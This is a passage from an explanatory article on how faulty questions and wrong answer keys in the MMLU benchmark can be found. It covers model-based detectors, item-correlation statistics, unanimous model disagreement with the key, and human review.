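Correcting MMLU's answer key does not solve the problem of memorisation, because a model can memorise a correct key as easily as a faulty one. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was given MMLU questions with one wrong option hidden and filled in the exact missing text 57% of the time. In their own test, the strongest models were given only the answer options of a medical question and wrote a matching question about a quarter of the time. The models may have inferred some of these questions from distinctive options, because they almost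 never continued a question word for word when given its first half. MMLU-CF, a variant designed to avoid contamination, uses different questions and keeps its test set private.

A correct answer key also doesn't show that a test measures what people think it measures. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked models to answer the same questions in their own words, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Much of a multiple-choice score therefore depends on recognising the answer among the options or narrowing them down. Larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same developer also grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so the multiple-choice format had understated that lead.

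## Can faulty questions be found without checking every one by hand?

Checking the other 8,342 test questions by hand would take more work than checking the first 5,700. Gema and colleagues therefore tested whether language models could find the faulty ones, using the MMLU-Redux labels as the standard.

### Asking a model whether a question is "ok"

The researchers gave each model a question, its four options and MMLU's answer, and asked it to choose one of two labels. "Ok" meant that the question and options were understandable and the answer was right, and "not ok" covered every kind of fault. They tested the models with an instruction alone and with two worked examples of each kind of fault, each with and without a step-by-step prompt based on the annotators' checks. The step-by-step prompt asked for a one-word verdict on each check and no explanation, so the model had little room to work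 through a chemistry problem before judging MMLU's answer.

The main measure was F2, which combines recall (the share of faulty questions that a detector flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The more common F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), weights the two equally. A detector with 80% recall and 20% precision scores 32 on F1 and 50 on F2. One with 20% recall and 80% precision also scores 32 on F1, but only 24 on F2. Favouring recall makes sense here because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed fault stays in the test.

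All four models got their best F2 scores with worked examples and the step-by-step checks. The team then tried adding five passages per question, retrieved from Wikipedia or MS MARCO, a collection of web text.

| Model | Best F2 without retrieval | Best F2 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.29 | 41.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.58 | 36.87 |
| GPT-4o | 31.36 | 29.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.10 | 24.67 |

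Claude's score of 41.92 came when it was given Wikipedia passages. With MS MARCO passages, its recall was slightly higher, at 84%, but its F1 was only 28. Those two numbers imply a precision of roughly 17%, so about five in six of the questions it flagged were false alarms.

The 17% is approximate because the scores appear to be averages over subjects. The paper's subject tables confirm this for the tests without retrieval, which cover ten subjects with 100 questions each. Those tables also contain mistakes, such as giving Claude an F1 of zero in virology but a recall of 77%, which is impossible.

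The same tables can be used to compare the models with two simple baselines, which the paper doesn't do. About 15% of the questions in the ten subjects are faulty, so a reviewer picking questions at random would have a precision of about 15%. A detector that called every question faulty would have an average F2 of 38.8, which is higher than any score for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Llama and three points below Claude's best.

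Claude did better than this suggests when it had worked examples and no retrieved passages. Its recall and F2 scores imply that, in nine of the ten subjects, it flagged 169 questions and found 81 of the 151 faulty ones, so nearly half of its flags were right. In the tenth, college mathematics, it missed the only faulty question. But 44 of the 81 were in virology, where more than half of the questions are faulty anyway. In the other eight subjects, it found 37 of 94 faulty questions, and about three in ten of its flags were right.

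### Training a detector on artificial errors

Gema and colleagues also trained a model to find faulty questions. Training required many examples, so they made their own by introducing errors into questions from existing human-labelled datasets. The resulting dataset, LabelChaos, has about 264,000 questions. To create a wrong answer key, they marked a randomly chosen wrong option as correct. To create a question with no correct answer, they replaced the correct option with "all of the above" or similar wording. They split options in the wrong places to imitate copying errors. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the wording of some questions unclear and to write a second correct option for others.

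They then tuned Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the other four, on a mixture in which half the questions were faulty. It reached an F2 of 44.75, higher than the 41.9 that the paper's conclusion presents as the best result.

The two scores aren't comparable, though. The small model's published recall, F1 and F2 all match exactly if it flagged 353 questions across the ten subjects, including 86 of the 152 faulty ones. Its score therefore seems to be calculated over all 1,000 questions together, not averaged over subjects. Calculated the same way, the score for Claude with worked examples would be at least 46, and flagging every question would score 47. The small model found slightly more faults than Claude but raised many more false alarms. Training on a mixture in which half the questions were faulty may have taught it to expect too many errors.

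These models are now more than two years old, and the results say little about how well a current model would do.

### Finding odd patterns in past results

Researchers can also find suspicious questions without reading them, using only a record of which models got which questions right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrowed this idea from educational testing. On a sound question, models with high total scores should do better than models with low ones. If they do worse, the question may be faulty.

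Suppose five models take a ten-question test, and 1 means that a model's answer matches the key.

| Model | Total score | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between the marks on question 1 and the total scores is +0.90. For question 2 it is −0.54, because the two strongest models, A and B, lost the mark and the weakest, E, got it. A wrong answer key could produce this pattern, since A and B would lose the mark for giving the correct answer, while E could get it with a wrong guess that matched the key.

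The method relies on an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's total score captures everything the test can show about its ability. Truong and colleagues prove that if this is true, and if a model's result on one question doesn't affect its result on another, then the results follow the Rasch model:

P(model *i* gets question *j* right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>)

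Here θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability on every question, so no question should correlate negatively with the total score or with any other question.

A negative correlation can also mean that the test measures more than one ability. If models that are strong in mathematics tend to be weak in law, a good law question could look suspicious on a test made up mostly of mathematics. The method also can't flag a question that every model misses, because scores on that question don't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

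Truong and colleagues collected results from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks. They ranked the questions by their average correlation with the other questions, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 were flawed, a precision of 84%, and precision was lower on the others.

This figure doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. The team checked this separately on GSM8K, where Vendrow's group had already identified 88 bad questions. Many of these appeared early in the list ranked by the statistics, but they quickly became less frequent further down. Each statistic also missed some bad questions that the others flagged.

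Four of the nine benchmarks were parts of MMLU. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the flagged questions in clinical knowledge and professional medicine. In one question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises. In another, the patient's symptoms fit two diagnoses. For MMLU-Redux, Gema's annotators marked only one question out of 100 as faulty in each of these subjects. The medical reviewers may have been stricter, but the annotators may also have missed faults that a specialist would notice.

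The method needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* already provides these for MMLU, with results from 71 models on 13,868 questions, nearly the whole test. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, so almost all of the work is human review.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), two of whom were Truong's co-authors, later compared many such statistics in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. They measured how often each statistic ranked a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. On five MMLU subjects, a question's ordinary correlation with the rest of the test did so 87% of the time, and their new statistic did so 86% of the time. These figures are probably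 too high, because the list of bad questions came from Truong's review, which covered only questions that a similar statistic had already flagged.

Signals based on the probabilities that models assign to the answer options have worked less well so far. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, these signals flagged between two and four of the nine faulty questions in the part of the sample that overlapped with MMLU-Redux.

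### When every model rejects the key

If many strong models choose the same answer and it differs from the key, there is good reason to suspect the key is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU in a preprint dated 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

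The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and six cases remain unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already identified 34 of the 63 errors, and 29 were new. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that differed from both the models' answer and the key's.

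One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer marked correct is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The 29 new errors are stronger evidence than the other 34, which were already known. Even if the answer key is right in all six unresolved cases, the models would have identified a real error in 29 of the 35 new disputes (83%).

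But the method misses most wrong keys. All 12 models rejected only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. This is partly because unanimity among 12 models is a strict requirement. If each model had a 93% chance of giving the true answer, independently of the others, all 12 would do so only 42% of the time. The method would also miss an error if even one model had memorised the wrong key. Requiring only ten or eleven models to agree would catch more errors, probably with more false alarms.

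### When agreement is misleading

Agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from one small model answering the same question repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. On MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, all eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, but 100 of those shared answers (13.4%) did not match the answer key. The figure was 6.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size built for medical reasoning. On the much harder MedXpertQA, it was 79.0% for Qwen3-8B.

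This is consistent with Yue and Vance's result, because the 13.4% is the share of unanimous answers that disagree with the key, whether the key is right or wrong. Yue and Vance took unanimous answers that disagreed with the key and investigated which was correct. Wang and colleagues treated the key as correct, so some of their 100 "wrong" answers may be right. Truong's medical reviewers found MedQA questions that left out necessary clinical details or had options too similar to tell apart.

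However, many of the 100 are probably real mistakes by the model. Wang and colleagues showed the model retrieved evidence against its unanimous answers. Across three medical benchmarks, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the answers that the key marked wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of those that matched the key. The model kept most of the disputed answers, which could be due to either a persistent misconception or a faulty key.

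Different models also share mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a test with questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The figure was 26% to 27% after the questions were shuffled to break any real connection between the models' answers. Twelve models agreeing is therefore weaker evidence than twelve independent experts agreeing.

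The medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal shows how much doubt this leaves. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve of their models missed, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. A newer model, acting as reviewer, found fault with the answer key on 65 of the 107 and accepted it on the other 42.

### What human reviewers add

Flagging a question doesn't show what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, researchers checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam papers. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were just hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question that the models didn't have.

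People also need to look for faults that cause no disagreement, since most of MMLU's faulty questions have a fault other than a wrong key. If a question has two correct options and the key is one of them, the models may all choose the key and the question will look sound. A missing country or date can also go unnoticed if every model makes the same assumption as the question's writer.

Human reviewers disagree too, so one opinion is often not enough. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students examined 250 answers that had been marked wrong and decided whether the fault lay with the question, the grading or the model. Two students reviewed 196 of them and disagreed on 56, or 29%. A third review settled each disagreement.

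Nobody can tell from the flags alone how many errors remain, because the flagged questions aren't a random sample. Yue and Vance's figures allow only a rough guess. If unanimity catches 40% of wrong keys everywhere, the 29 new errors suggest that MMLU-Redux left about 70 uncorrected, about 40 of them still undiscovered. Someone would have to check a random sample of the unflagged questions to test that estimate.
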